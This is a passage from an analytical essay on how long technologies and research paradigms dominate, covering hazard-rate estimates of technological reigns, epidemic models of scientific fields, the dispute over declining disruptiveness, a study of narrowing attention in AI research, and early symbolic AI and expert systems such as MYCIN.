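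They also stopped improving on this measure. The record rose 3.6-fold between 1945 and 1976 and has not risen in the fifty years since. A technology can thus lead for much longer than it improves. Someone forecasting returns to research needs to know how long a technology improves, but most published durations are closer to how long it leads.

### Some dated successions

The table gives the years for which a technology dominated, with the rule behind each date.

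| Technology and successor | Start | Crossover in performance | End of dominance | Years | Dating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filament lamp, fluorescent tube | 1880 | 1938 | 1951 | 71 | First sale; light per watt; total light produced in the United States |
| Piston aircraft, jet | 1906 | 1945 | 1945 | 39 | Official speed record |
| Tube computer, transistor computer | 1946 | not measured | 1956 | 10 | First machine of each kind |
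| 14-inch disk drive, 8-inch drive | 1962 | about 1985 | about 1985 | 23 | First sale; capacity needed for mainframes |
| Sailing ship, steamship | unknown | varied by route | 1883 | unknown | British registered tonnage |
| Jet aircraft, no successor yet | 1945 | none | none | 81 so far | Official speed record |
| Transistor computer, no successor yet | 1956 | none | none | 70 so far | First machine of each kind |

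The end date for tube computers is the least satisfactory because it marks the arrival of the first transistor machine, when tube computers were still dominant. The end date for sail is better, but no one can say when sail became dominant.

The date at which one technology succeeds another can also differ by decades depending on whether it is judged by performance or by sales. The compact fluorescent lamp gave far more light per watt than a filament bulb when it went on sale in 1980. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, found that compact fluorescents did not reach 2.5 percent of light-bulb sales in the industrialised countries they studied until 2000.

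### Cement, glass and minicomputers

Fixing a rule in advance and applying it to whole industries makes the dates less arbitrary. Anderson and Tushman did this in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990) for American cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982.

Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman looked for technological discontinuities, meaning innovations that sharply raised the best performance on an industry's main measure. For cement, this measure was the output of the largest kiln, and for minicomputers it was processor speed. After a discontinuity, rival versions of the new technology compete during an "era of ferment". This era ends with a dominant design, which they defined as a configuration that takes more than half of new sales or installations and keeps that share for at least four years. Incremental improvement then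 continues until the next discontinuity.

A companion study from 1986 dated the breaks in cement-making to 1896, when a new process burned powdered coal in the kiln; 1909, when Thomas Edison patented a much longer kiln; and 1966, when one company installed a kiln far larger than any before it. The gaps are 13 and 57 years. For minicomputers, the breaks came in 1965 and 1971, only six years apart. Computing probably does move faster than cement, but these gaps aren't enough to show it, because a 25-year record of minicomputers could not have contained a 57-year gap, and cement had a short gap too.

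Anderson and Tushman found that the length of the era of ferment, when rival designs compete, depended on how the discontinuity affected existing skills. They had expected this era to last longer when the discontinuity made those skills obsolete, because engineers would then have no shared knowledge to guide their choice. They also found that the version that caused the discontinuity never became the dominant design, and that the design that did was never the most advanced available. Dating a paradigm from its dominant design therefore gives a later start than dating it from the first breakthrough.

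They also found that most technical progress came during eras of ferment, before the industry had settled on a design. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of the S-curve. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, for example, places the period of rapid progress after a dominant design is established. The method may partly explain the disagreement, because a study that identifies breaks by looking for jumps in performance will find much progress near them. It would also miss a successor that starts out worse than the old technology, as the transistor did on most measures.

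### How long a technology takes to get going

Bento and Wilson measured only the flat opening stretch of the S-curve, which they call the formative phase, for 16 energy technologies. They prefer to date its start from the first series production, rather than from a prototype or one-off sale. The phase ends when the technology reaches 2.5 percent of its potential market. For cars in the United States, it ran from 1888 to 1911.

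The average was 22 years and the median 20, but cases ranged from 4 years for an oil-refining method to 85 for the stationary steam engine. Jet aircraft took 7 years, nuclear power 13, steamships 19 and electric bicycles 35.

Estimates of how long a technology's formative phase lasted depend heavily on the starting point. Inventors built the first wind turbines for electricity around 1890, but series production began in Denmark only in 1977. Wind power's formative phase lasted 15 years if counted from 1977, but 115 years if counted from the first turbines to the latest plausible end point. When Bento and Wilson used the earliest start and latest end for every technology, the average rose from 22 years to 75.

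A 2018 study led by Robert Gross of Imperial College London shows the same sensitivity. According to the website Resilience, it found that nuclear power, gas turbines, solar cells and wind turbines took an average of 43 years to become established, and none was dominant by then. Bento and Wilson's figures for nuclear, gas and wind average 18 years, but Gross and his colleagues included the years of discovery, development and demonstration.

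Bento and Wilson found some evidence that a technology gets going faster when it can use existing infrastructure, as wind turbines did with the electricity grid. Such technologies took 17 years on average to get going, while those that needed new infrastructure or habits took 31. The difference depends heavily on the steam engine, one of only six technologies in the second group. Without it, the group's average falls to about 20 years.

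War may have mattered more. Oil cracking, jets and nuclear power are large technologies that had fairly short formative phases, and all three benefited from military buyers who cared little about price. These cases are few, but they suggest that the length of a formative phase depends on how much effort people put in as well as on the technology.

### Perez's half-centuries

Perez works at a much larger scale. Each of her technological revolutions is a cluster of related technologies that changes how the whole economy operates, usually with the help of a cheap new input such as coal, steel, oil or microchips. She dates each one from a "big-bang", an event that opens up a new range of profitable innovations:

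| Revolution | Opening event | Year | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | 1771 | 58 |
| Steam and railways | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive | 1829 | 46 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant | 1875 | 33 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's first Model T | 1908 | 63 |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor | 1971 | 55 so far |

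Earlier writers on long waves, such as Nikolai Kondratiev and Joseph Schumpeter, dated them by upswings and downswings in economic growth. Perez's periods differ from theirs because she dates the spread of the technologies instead. Her method at least avoids the circular reasoning of inferring a revolution from a slump and then using that revolution to explain the slump.

She also argues that the intervals are long because firms, consumers and governments that have adapted to one set of technologies favour innovations that fit it and resist those that do not. Public institutions typically lag firms by twenty or thirty years. The argument explains why change might be slow and then sudden, but not why the intervals should last fifty years rather than thirty or ninety.

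The four completed gaps are too few to establish a regular period. They average exactly 50 years, but even if the dates were undisputed and the gaps independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from about 29 to 71 years.

The dates are also open to dispute. Henry Bessemer announced his steel process in 1856, Karl Benz patented his car in 1886 and Bell Labs produced the transistor in 1947. Replacing Perez's last three dates with these would give gaps of 58, 27, 30 and 61 years. Perez could fairly reply that a revolution begins when entrepreneurs can see the profits, which may be well after the invention. But judging when that happened takes hindsight, and a historian who expects waves of about half a century may unintentionally prefer events that produce them.

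### What hindsight and missing cases do to the dates

Hindsight affects nearly every date in these records. Some of Bento and Wilson's alternative end points require knowing the technology's eventual size, such as the year it reached 10 percent of its final capacity. Anderson and Tushman's rule cannot identify a dominant design until four years after it takes over. In 1976 nobody knew that the SR-71's record would last. An engineer in 1938 might have thought that piston aircraft had already peaked, because the overall speed record had not moved since 1934, but it rose twice in spring 1939.

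Lists of successions also leave out successors that failed. Bento and Wilson studied 16 technologies that all reached a mass market, and they say that failures should be studied too, such as American breeder reactors and synthetic fuels of the early 1980s, which governments tried to hurry into use. Leaving out such cases makes it look as though a newcomer takes over after a couple of decades, but most of the inferior newcomers that Sood and Tellis followed had not taken over.

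The effect on estimates of how long a technology stays dominant is less direct. When X-ray lithography failed to replace optical lithography, the optical method stayed dominant for longer. But a historian who starts with famous replacements will leave out any technology that outlasted every challenger, so the average period of dominance in the resulting list will be too short.

Technologies that are still dominant cause a similar problem, and this one has a simple remedy.

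### Counting reigns that have not ended

Excluding jets and transistors because they have no successor would discard two of the three longest-lasting paradigms in the table. Treating them as if they ended this year would also be wrong.

If the hazard rate is a constant λ per year, the probability that a reign lasts at least t years is e^(−λt). A reign that has ended contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood of the data, because it survived for t years and then ended. An unfinished one contributes only e^(−λt), because all we know is that it has survived so far. Multiplying these terms gives

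likelihood = λ^d · e^(−λT)

Here d is the number of endings and T is the total number of years observed, including the unfinished reigns. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives d/λ − T = 0, so

λ = d / T, and mean duration = T / d

Four paradigms in the table have known start and end dates. They were dominant for 71, 39, 10 and 23 years, a total of 143 years and an average of 36. Jets and transistors are still dominant and add another 151 years. Dividing the combined 294 years by the four endings gives an estimated mean of about 74 years, roughly double the average for the completed cases alone, and a hazard rate of about 1.4 percent a year.

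With only four endings in the data, the mean duration is still very uncertain, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 34 to 270 years. The rows were also chosen for convenience rather than at random.

The same calculation on Perez's dates gives 255 years and four endings, or a mean duration of 64 years instead of 50. The assumption of a constant hazard is more doubtful here, because her gaps are more even than such a process would usually produce. If her revolutions wear out after about half a century, the hazard should rise with age, and the fifth is due to end soon. If the evenness comes from the way she chose the dates, its age is much weaker evidence of when it will end. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Diaz Anadon, 2018) uses hazard models to study formative phases. Such models can allow the hazard to change with age, but estimating that change takes more endings than either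 list contains.

### Whether reigns are getting shorter

People often say that technologies now replace one another faster than they used to. The completed rows of the table seem to support this. The two paradigms that began before the First World War lasted 71 and 39 years, while the two that began after the Second World War lasted 10 and 23.

Leaving out paradigms that haven't ended yet can make paradigms seem to be getting shorter even when they aren't. Suppose a dominant paradigm has always had a 2 percent chance of ending each year, so the true average is 50 years. About 95 percent of the paradigms that became dominant in 1880 would have ended by 2026, after an average of 42 years. Only 60 percent of those that became dominant in 1980 would have ended, after an average of just under 20 years. A comparison of only the completed cases would therefore suggest that the average had fallen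 by about half.

Dividing paradigms more finely has the same effect. The table counts transistor computers as a single paradigm that has not yet ended, because they all switch currents with transistors. If integrated circuits count as a new paradigm from about 1965, and microprocessors as another from 1971, the table has two more endings but the same total number of years, so the estimated mean drops from 74 years to 49. Counting Burg and Ausubel's nine-year waves of chip density separately would lower it further. Historians rarely divide the filament lamp in this way, although the change from carbon to tungsten filaments in the early twentieth century was at least as large as some that now count as new generations of chip.

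Murmann and Frenken (2006) identified this as a general problem in research on dominant designs, where some studies follow whole products and others follow components. Bento and Wilson took their advice to use the highest level of complexity and studied power plants instead of turbines. This makes their sample a fairer test for acceleration, at least in the formative phase, and they found no clear trend.

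Their figures can be grouped by the date of first series production, leaving out the eighteenth-century steam engine:

| First series production | Technologies | Average formative phase, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1811–1888 | Steamships, locomotives, bicycles, cars | 22 |
| 1900–1908 | Motorcycles, gas power, coal power, washing machines | 18 |
| 1940s and 1950s | Oil cracking, jets, nuclear power | 8 |
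| 1970–1980 | Electric bicycles, wind power, mobile phones, compact fluorescent lamps | 21 |

The average fell from 22 years to 8, but the next group of technologies took about as long as those of the nineteenth century, so anyone who extrapolated the trend in 1970 would have been wrong. The recent average may even be too low, because the sample excluded slow starters from the 1970s that had not yet reached a mass market.

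Other studies have produced conflicting results. Bento and Wilson cite one by Golder and Tellis in which consumer products introduced after the Second World War took off sooner than earlier ones, and others in which launch dates made no difference. Some of the apparent acceleration may reflect a product's place within a larger system. Perez notes that air conditioning took 24 years from 1954 to reach 90 percent of new American cars, while radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took less than 8. By then the car industry and its customers had decades of practice in adopting improvements, and a new kind of tyre required little adjustment from either. The comparison does not show how soon something might replace the car.

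Classifying old and new technologies at the same level of detail, such as by type of engine or switching device, also removes the acceleration from the table. The fastest aircraft used piston engines for 39 years and have used jets for 81. Electronic computers used vacuum tubes for 10 years and have used transistors for 70.

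## How scientific fields grow and decline in publications and citations

Researchers who study how scientific fields grow and decline usually count papers, authors and citations. These counts measure a field's activity. Its progress is harder to measure, because scientific fields have no equivalent of aviation's air speed record. Activity and progress can also move in opposite directions. A field can publish more every year while its main questions stay open, or shrink because it has answered them.

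In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated that science had grown exponentially for about three centuries, doubling roughly every 15 years. He argued that this had to end, because otherwise there would eventually be more scientists than people. Growth in individual fields had often levelled off already. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) recounts that logistic curves fitted the number of authors or papers in many fields, as well as the number of known chemical elements. Price noticed that such curves could start climbing again. The discovery of elements slowed in the nineteenth century, then picked up when physicists' techniques revealed elements that chemists had missed.

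In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane offered a social explanation for the curve. She studied mathematicians working on finite groups and rural sociologists studying how farmers adopt innovations. In her account, an attractive discovery first draws a few people who have little contact with one another. The most productive of them then recruit students and collaborators, and the field grows quickly. Growth slows once researchers have solved the main problems or found them too hard, and people eventually leave.

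A field can slow down because it has solved its main problem, as well as because it has stopped making progress. After group theorists announced a complete list of the finite simple groups, from which all finite groups are built, in the early 1980s, many of them moved to other subjects. A chart of their papers on group theory would show a decline just after one of the great successes of twentieth-century mathematics.

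### Ideas that spread like infections

Bettencourt and colleagues modelled the growth of a field with equations that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases:

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Of N scientists in total, S might take up an idea, E have encountered it but not yet published on it, I are publishing on it, and R have stopped. New scientists join at a rate Λ, and β measures how effectively people who already use the idea pass it on. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, and ρ accounts for repeated contact, which can shorten it. A scientist publishes on the subject for an average of 1/γ years. One active scientist would pass the idea to β/γ people if everyone else were still open to it.

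One of the six fitted fields was the study of cosmic strings, thin threads of concentrated energy that may have formed in the early universe. Physicists proposed them in 1976 and later used them to explain how galaxies began to form. In the fitted model, the field starts with only 14 potential recruits and gains 159 more a year. An apprentice takes four years to publish, stays active for about seven months and passes the idea to 2.6 others. The model's curve closely follows the actual number of authors and looks much like a logistic curve.

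The slowdown probably occurred mainly because measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang favoured a rival theory, cosmological inflation, and fewer new authors took up cosmic strings. The model's equations do not represent evidence for or against an idea, so the model can reproduce the slowdown without including its likely cause.

A close fit is also easy to achieve with four starting populations and five rates to adjust. In *The power of a good idea* (2006), Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues had applied similar models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation in particle physics, after 1949. For Japan, the best fit of their simplest model implied that each user would pass the method to about 50 others, but other acceptable fits averaged 17. The historical record behind the study, which is more informative, shows that more than 80 percent of early users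 were graduate students or had recently finished their doctorates, and that older physicists mostly kept to the methods they knew. In Moscow, the influential physicist Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his seminar.

Ideas seem to spread even more slowly between disciplines. *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (2009) examined research on kinesin, a protein that carries material inside cells, and estimated incubation periods of 4 to 15.5 years.

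These models have the usual difficulty predicting how large a field will eventually become. In 2008, Bettencourt and colleagues expected research on quantum computing to begin levelling off within five to ten years, but it has expanded greatly since. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) recommends epidemic models mainly for the period when a field is expanding.

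### Papers per newcomer

Bettencourt and colleagues also tried to measure a field's productivity, using the formula

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

Both quantities are yearly counts, and C is a constant. As more newcomers arrive, papers per newcomer rise if α is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Field | α | Change in papers per newcomer when newcomers double |
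|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, after about 1995 | 1.37 | +29% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | +25% |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | +21% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | +9% |
| H5N1 bird flu | 0.87 | −9% |
| Prions | 0.78 | −14% |

They interpret an exponent above 1 as a sign of vitality and one below 1 as typical of "a dying subject matter". Their own cases contradict this. Research on bird flu was growing fast and showed no sign of levelling off, while cosmic strings had an exponent above 1 even as evidence against them accumulated. Papers per newcomer also depend on how many people sign each paper and how much established authors keep writing, neither of which measures how much researchers have learnt.

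The exponent was more informative for quantum computing. It was 1.00 until the mid-1990s, when theorists found algorithms that would beat ordinary computers at certain tasks and experimenters began to build the first devices. It then rose to 1.37. The rise could reflect better returns after those breakthroughs, but Bettencourt and colleagues note that the field also began to attract money and media attention.

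### A quick rise and a slow fall

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, followed fields past their peaks. They used 1.46 million papers posted by 2018 on arXiv, an online repository where authors tag each paper with one or more of 175 fields. The total number of papers doubled every six years, so they tracked each field's share of the total and fitted an asymmetric curve called the Gumbel distribution:

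share = (1/b) · e^(−z) · e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − a)/b

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, a is the year when its share peaks, and b sets the width of the curve. If b is 5 years, the share is about 1 percent of its maximum ten years before the peak and 32 percent ten years after it. Nearly two-thirds of the area under the curve comes after the peak.

A field can publish more papers each year even as its share of the repository falls. In this example, the number of papers keeps rising for about four years after the share peaks, because the repository as a whole is growing by 12 percent a year. If b is more than about 8.7 years, the field's share eventually shrinks more slowly than the repository grows, so the field never publishes fewer papers than the year before, even though its share declines for decades.

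Singh and colleagues reported a good fit for 66 of 72 fields, but they had chosen those 72 from the original 175 for having at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of that peak. These criteria excluded fields that had kept growing or had revived, so the result doesn't show that fields in general rise and fall once. A field can also decline under one name and continue under others. Chavalarias and Cointet (2013), in *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, describe a typical life cycle in which fields renew their concepts by branching and merging.

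Singh and colleagues then divided each field's life into five stages. The first covers the earliest 2.5 percent of the fitted curve, and the last covers the final 16 percent.

| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fields tagged on each paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Fields an author works in over a career | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Papers an author posts over a career | 55 | 27 |
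| How far an author is through those papers | 8% | 60% |

Early papers also combined more distant subjects, such as biology and physics. This difference had disappeared by the middle stage, when a field peaked. Papers from the second stage, just before the peak, received the most citations.

The contrast between authors may be due in large part to the data. Singh and colleagues could follow only people with an ORCID, a personal identifier introduced in 2012. Anyone who posted a paper in a new field in 1993 and later registered for an ORCID must have stayed in research for about two decades, and will usually have a long list of papers with the 1993 one near the beginning. Research teams have also grown throughout science, so later stages would tend to have larger teams even if a field's age made no difference.

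### Citations in large fields

Johan Chu and James Evans studied 90 million papers for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) and found that when a field publishes more papers a year, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already famous, and its list of most-cited papers changes more slowly. An immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, describes such a field as ossified.

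Chu and Evans attributed this to limited attention. If a researcher can read 100 papers a year, she can cover a tenth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only a thousandth of one that publishes 100,000. In the larger field, she will rely more on papers that everyone knows, and a new idea is less likely to get enough readers at once.

Genetics offers some support for this explanation. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* reports that biologists neglect highly promising human genes that they could study with existing methods. A field like this could still have good opportunities even if its researchers kept returning to the same subjects.

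A stable list of famous papers does not by itself show that progress has slowed. Biologists may cite the same laboratory method for decades because it works, while making new discoveries with it. Progress is also difficult to judge directly. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* quotes the view that thousands of articles a year have brought "no major conceptual innovation" in the overall understanding of the brain for more than half a century. This is a demanding standard, and neuroscientists could have learnt a great deal about particular circuits and diseases without meeting it.

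### The dispute over disruptive papers

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk claimed in 2023 that papers and patents were becoming less disruptive. As *Pandora's Box* (2023) reports, they used 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. Their measure, the CD index, reflects whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

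A paper's disruption index is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If 6 later papers cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 2 cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Park and colleagues found that the average index had fallen by more than 90 percent for papers in every broad field since 1945, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant.

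*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the fall to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. A fault in the plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with this score from the published charts, though the averages still included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents that were recorded as having no references and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some.

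Databases gradually became more complete, and this alone could produce a steep decline in the average disruptiveness score. Papers with no recorded references get the maximum score of 1. Suppose their share falls from 30 percent to 3 percent while all other papers score 0.02. The average then falls from 0.31 to 0.05, although no paper has become less disruptive. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers and patents with the maximum score, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

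*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with a regression that controls for missing references. Disruptiveness scores still fell over time, but the estimated drop for papers by 1969 was only 0.013, while papers with no recorded references scored 0.69 higher. There is a reasonable case that patents became somewhat less disruptive, but the effect for papers is much smaller than it first appeared and could still depend on the database.

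The same fault may affect another result from Singh and colleagues, who found that papers from a field's earliest stage were the most disruptive. They counted only citations within arXiv. The first papers in the repository had few earlier ones there to cite, so many would have appeared to build on no earlier work.

### A count of ideas in computer science

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to AI in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They argue that breakthroughs recombine existing ideas, so if everyone converges on the latest success, the field keeps fewer of the other ideas that could be combined into the next one.

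The study's main data are 7.18 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured how concentrated attention was by taking ten characteristic keywords from each abstract and calculating a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 between 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, and 2025. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent over the same period.

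Lu and colleagues also sorted each author's yearly output into AI, systems or theory. They found 918,862 changes of subfield, 54 percent of which ended in AI. An author who alternates between AI and systems makes half of her moves into AI, so a share of 54 percent can reflect a small net gain. The other 46 percent of moves either left AI or went between systems and theory, so AI's net gain was at least 8 percent of all moves, or about 70,000 over 35 years. AI gained people in every year of the data, so the inflow did not begin with the transformer.

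Authors were most likely to move into AI at an academic age of 31.8, counted in years from their first publication. The paper calls these researchers mid-career, but most of them would be in their fifties. By contrast, young physicists led the spread of Feynman diagrams. The two results may measure different things, since a student who starts out in AI never moves into it.

Peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgements also fell, from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 5. However, all the reviews before 2021 came from a single conference, and most of the other venues joined the sample in 2023 or 2024.

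To count ideas, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as one idea. A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It counts as dead after three years without being stable, but it can come back. They fitted the number of active nouns with a logistic curve on top of a baseline. After year td, they multiplied the curve by e^(−d(t − td)), so that it decays at a rate d instead of staying at its ceiling. They report that each breakthrough raised the ceiling, and that the fall below it was modest after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, but severe after the transformer. The number of active nouns already seemed to be bending downward in the large language model period. They conclude that cycles are getting shorter and using up their ideas faster.

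### Whether the cycles are getting shorter

The fitted curves only weakly support that conclusion. Lu and colleagues write about cycles for AlexNet, the transformer and language models, but in their methods section they divide the data into the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 and after 2017, so language models have no separate curve. Each curve has six adjustable numbers, and the middle period has at most six yearly observations, so the formula could fit almost any smooth series of that length. The dates do not show the cycles getting shorter either. The transformer came five years after AlexNet, and the latest expansion began five years after the transformer, in 2022.

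Lu and colleagues admit that the period since 2022 is "too thin for a definitive claim". Their definition of a stable idea makes the last years of their curve especially unreliable. They count a noun as stable in 2025 only if ten papers use it in 2026, but their data end in December 2025. Applied literally, the rule leaves no stable nouns in 2025, so no new ideas can be counted that year and some old ones will seem to have disappeared. The curve would fall at the end even if researchers were using as many ideas as before.

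Vocabulary is also a rough stand-in for ideas. A noun that appears in one of every 50,000 abstracts will appear about 4 times in a year with 200,000 papers and 12 times in a year with 600,000, so it becomes a stable idea simply because people publish more. This would raise the apparent ceiling. A new idea may use old words, as the transformer did with "attention", while a new disease or product name counts as an idea. Since 2022, many authors have also used language models to polish their abstracts, which could make their vocabulary more alike even if their research is as varied as before. Lu and colleagues found the same patterns using phrases instead of single nouns, which reduces the problem of old words with new meanings but not the effects of growing output or language models.

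Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology, though it fits their argument less well. New nouns became more common as cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, matured in the 2010s. They then declined and rose again after 2018, when AlphaFold began predicting protein structures with AI. The second peak in new nouns was much lower, but the number of active nouns rose strongly. Lu and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold revived old questions about structures that biologists had been unable to solve. If so, breakthroughs can either reduce or restore a field's variety.

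Even an accurate count of ideas would measure their variety, not the returns to research. AI kept progressing as the field's attention narrowed, and METR's time horizons kept doubling through most of that period. Spending on AI also grew rapidly, so this does not show that returns per unit of effort did not fall.

### Is convergence a problem?

Lu and colleagues acknowledge the Kuhnian reply that normal science is productive partly because a community stops arguing about fundamentals and works on the same problems, so convergence could mean that a paradigm is working well. They answer that they are concerned with what remains when the paradigm is exhausted. They think a field can exploit its current paradigm and still keep enough variety for a successor, if its institutions protect that variety. Their best example is neural networks, which a minority of researchers kept working on for decades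 after most of the field had given up on them.

Lu and colleagues also worry that some reforms would make matters worse. Several AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation with 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, this rule made the accepted papers cluster around the tastes of those five. They present the simulation only as an illustration, and its result depends heavily on their assumption that distance from a reviewer's tastes counts against a paper 7.5 times as much as the same distance from its author's expertise.

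Their answer to the Kuhnian would be stronger if they could show that narrower fields wait longer for a successor. By their own count, large language models arrived after five years of narrowing and raised the ceiling on ideas again, which is evidence against a longer wait. Someone could dismiss this case by treating language models as an extension of the transformer, but that would leave only AlexNet and the transformer as evidence that stronger breakthroughs exhaust a field faster.

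## Symbolic AI, expert systems and statistical learning as successive paradigms

There have been too few breakthroughs since 2012 to show how often AI research changes paradigm, but the field has more than fifty years of earlier history. Historians usually divide that period into symbolic AI, expert systems and statistical learning. As in the sequence from vacuum tubes to chips, each approach produced admired results, then disappointed and was replaced. It is harder to establish whether returns to research also rose and fell, because AI researchers seldom measured performance in ways that were comparable from year to year before the late 1980s.

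### Reasoning as search

The exemplar of symbolic AI was the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems in logic by working backwards. To prove a statement B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to avoid trying every possible step. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

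Newell and Simon later generalised the idea in their physical symbol system hypothesis of 1976, which holds that a machine for storing and manipulating symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A good research problem was therefore one that a programmer could state completely in symbols, such as a proof, a puzzle, a game of chess or a simulated world of toy blocks. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes a tacit assumption that whatever solved these small problems would also solve large ones.

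If each step offers b choices, a search d steps deep has b^d possible sequences. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead two moves by each side means examining 1.5 million sequences, and four moves by each side more than 2 trillion. Researchers called this growth the combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times as fast cannot look ahead even one more move by each side in the same time. Programmers learnt to skip lines of play that could not affect the choice, which at best doubled the search depth, but the number of sequences still grew exponentially.

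Symbolic AI also comes closest to having a curve of performance against effort in chess. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his program Belle against one another at different search depths. Each extra half-move of search raised a version's rating by roughly 200 points, though by less at greater depths, and multiplied the computation several times. Returns to computation therefore fell steeply. But computers became cheaper so quickly that ratings kept rising for decades, and in 1997 a program beat the world champion. Simon had predicted in 1957 that this would take ten years, so computer chess failed mainly in comparison with what its founders had promised.

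Most other work in the field left no such figures. Koch and Peterson report that DARPA, the American defence research agency, gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 and for decades sent the leading laboratories two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its programme managers judged progress partly by how confident or nervous a speaker seemed. A researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled the performance metric of those years as "Oh my God it does that?" Historians can trace much of the money, but they cannot calculate progress per dollar because nobody recorded the progress.

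In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no area of AI had achieved the impact its founders promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion for much of the failure. British funding then shrank to a few universities. Many histories treat the report as the start of a first "AI winter", a period of declining funding and interest, but Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, argues that the field grew steadily throughout the 1970s. According to Haigh, membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23 percent a year.

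Researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion by the early 1970s, yet membership grew afterwards. Symbolic AI therefore did not simply boom, run into that obstacle and collapse. Membership measures activity, so it doesn't show whether each researcher was achieving less.

### Knowledge in place of search

Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, and his colleagues at Stanford were among the newcomers working on a way around it. They reduced the amount of search by giving programs a specialist's knowledge. In 1965 they began DENDRAL, a program to infer a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, which records the fragments the molecule breaks into. For one amine with twenty carbon atoms, the chemical formula allows nearly 15 million structures. DENDRAL's rules about mass spectra reduced these to about 1.3 million, and its rules about a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance,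 reduced them to one.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford developed in the 1970s, became the exemplar for later expert systems. It recommended antibiotics for serious infections, using several hundred rules that doctors had helped to write. A typical rule held that if an organism was rod-shaped, grew without oxygen and failed to hold a certain stain, there was evidence of strength 0.6 that it was *Bacteroides*. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths x and y, MYCIN combined them as

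x + y(1 − x)

so that 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. The Stanford group later took out the medical rules and kept the program that applied them, so that other developers could fill it with rules about another subject. A good problem was now a narrow field with an expert who could explain how to decide.

MYCIN was also tested in a blind trial, which was unusual for its time. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues gave ten cases of meningitis to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford and several less experienced people. Eight outside experts then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had made them. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the specialists. Each percentage is based on 80 judgements, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only 52 to 50. That margin is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but the trial is good evidence that it was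 about as good as a specialist on such cases. Hospitals never adopted it for routine care, in part because a doctor had to spend about half an hour typing in answers.

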